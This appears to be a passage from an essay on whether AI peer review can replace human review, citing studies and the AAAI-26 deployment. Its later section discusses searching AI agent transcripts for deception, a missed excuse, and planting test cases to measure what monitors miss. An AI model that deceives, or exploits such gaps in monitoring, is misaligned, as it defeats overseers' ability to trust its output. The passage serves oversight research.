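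In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects to how they measured quality. One of their judges was ChatGPT, which may rate another model's review more highly because the two reason in similar ways. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. This objection is serious because a reader who has not studied the paper can assess whether a review is clear, thorough and polite, but not whether its central criticism is right.

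Direct comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

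The largest real deployment was at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Li reports that authors surveyed preferred the AI review to the human reviews in most categories, but ranked weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length as its worst faults. They did not have to answer the AI review, whereas journals usually expect authors to respond to every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points on a single paper. A model may write each point in seconds, but an author may need hours to answer it, so false alarms that look harmless in a benchmark could take up a great deal of authors' time in practice.

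AI can also check a review written by a person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which feedback from a model changed the reports that human reviewers wrote. Because the trial was randomised, the changes can be attributed to the feedback, but the changed reports were not necessarily more accurate. Li accepts that such feedback can be useful, but points out that this tells us little about AI reviewing alone.

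### What people saw and which check was missing

The investigators saw write-ups, selected quotations and the passages they chose to open. They delegated the reading, the choice of what deserved attention and much of the interpretation. At AAAI-26, people saw the AI review alongside the human ones. In the full process that Wei and colleagues simulated, models wrote the reviews, discussed them and made the decision. If a conference adopted that process, no person would examine the paper at any stage.

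The two cases also differ in how avoidable this was. Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, regardless of how much they trusted their agents. The papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics set had a median length of 13 pages, and an expert can read one in an afternoon. A conference with tens of thousands of submissions may struggle to find enough experts, but it can still have a person read any particular paper.

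The investigation most needed an estimate of what its searches had missed. Wijk and colleagues read some random passages but don't report a miss rate. Reading 300 random excerpts of 2,000 words, at about eight minutes each, would have taken them 40 hours, or a little over 13 per investigator, and more if they had to look up the context. If they had found nothing that the searches had overlooked, they could have concluded that less than about 1% of excerpts contained such a miss.

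Even so, if the transcripts averaged two million tokens, the whole set would contain almost a million excerpts, and 1% of them is nearly 10,000. Planting a few cases of deception would have tested the searches more directly, especially if some came with a plausible excuse of the kind the second analyst accepted.

An all-AI review panel lacks a check on the errors its members share. A conference can require reviewers to check citations by opening the source and calculations by running the numbers. It could also plant errors in a few papers each year and count how many the panel finds. Neither method would show whether a result is important or new. Zubeldia and colleagues left those questions out of their benchmark because they are hard to quantify. In another study cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems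 but missed problems of interpretation and context. A person who reads the paper may catch those, although experts often disagree about them.
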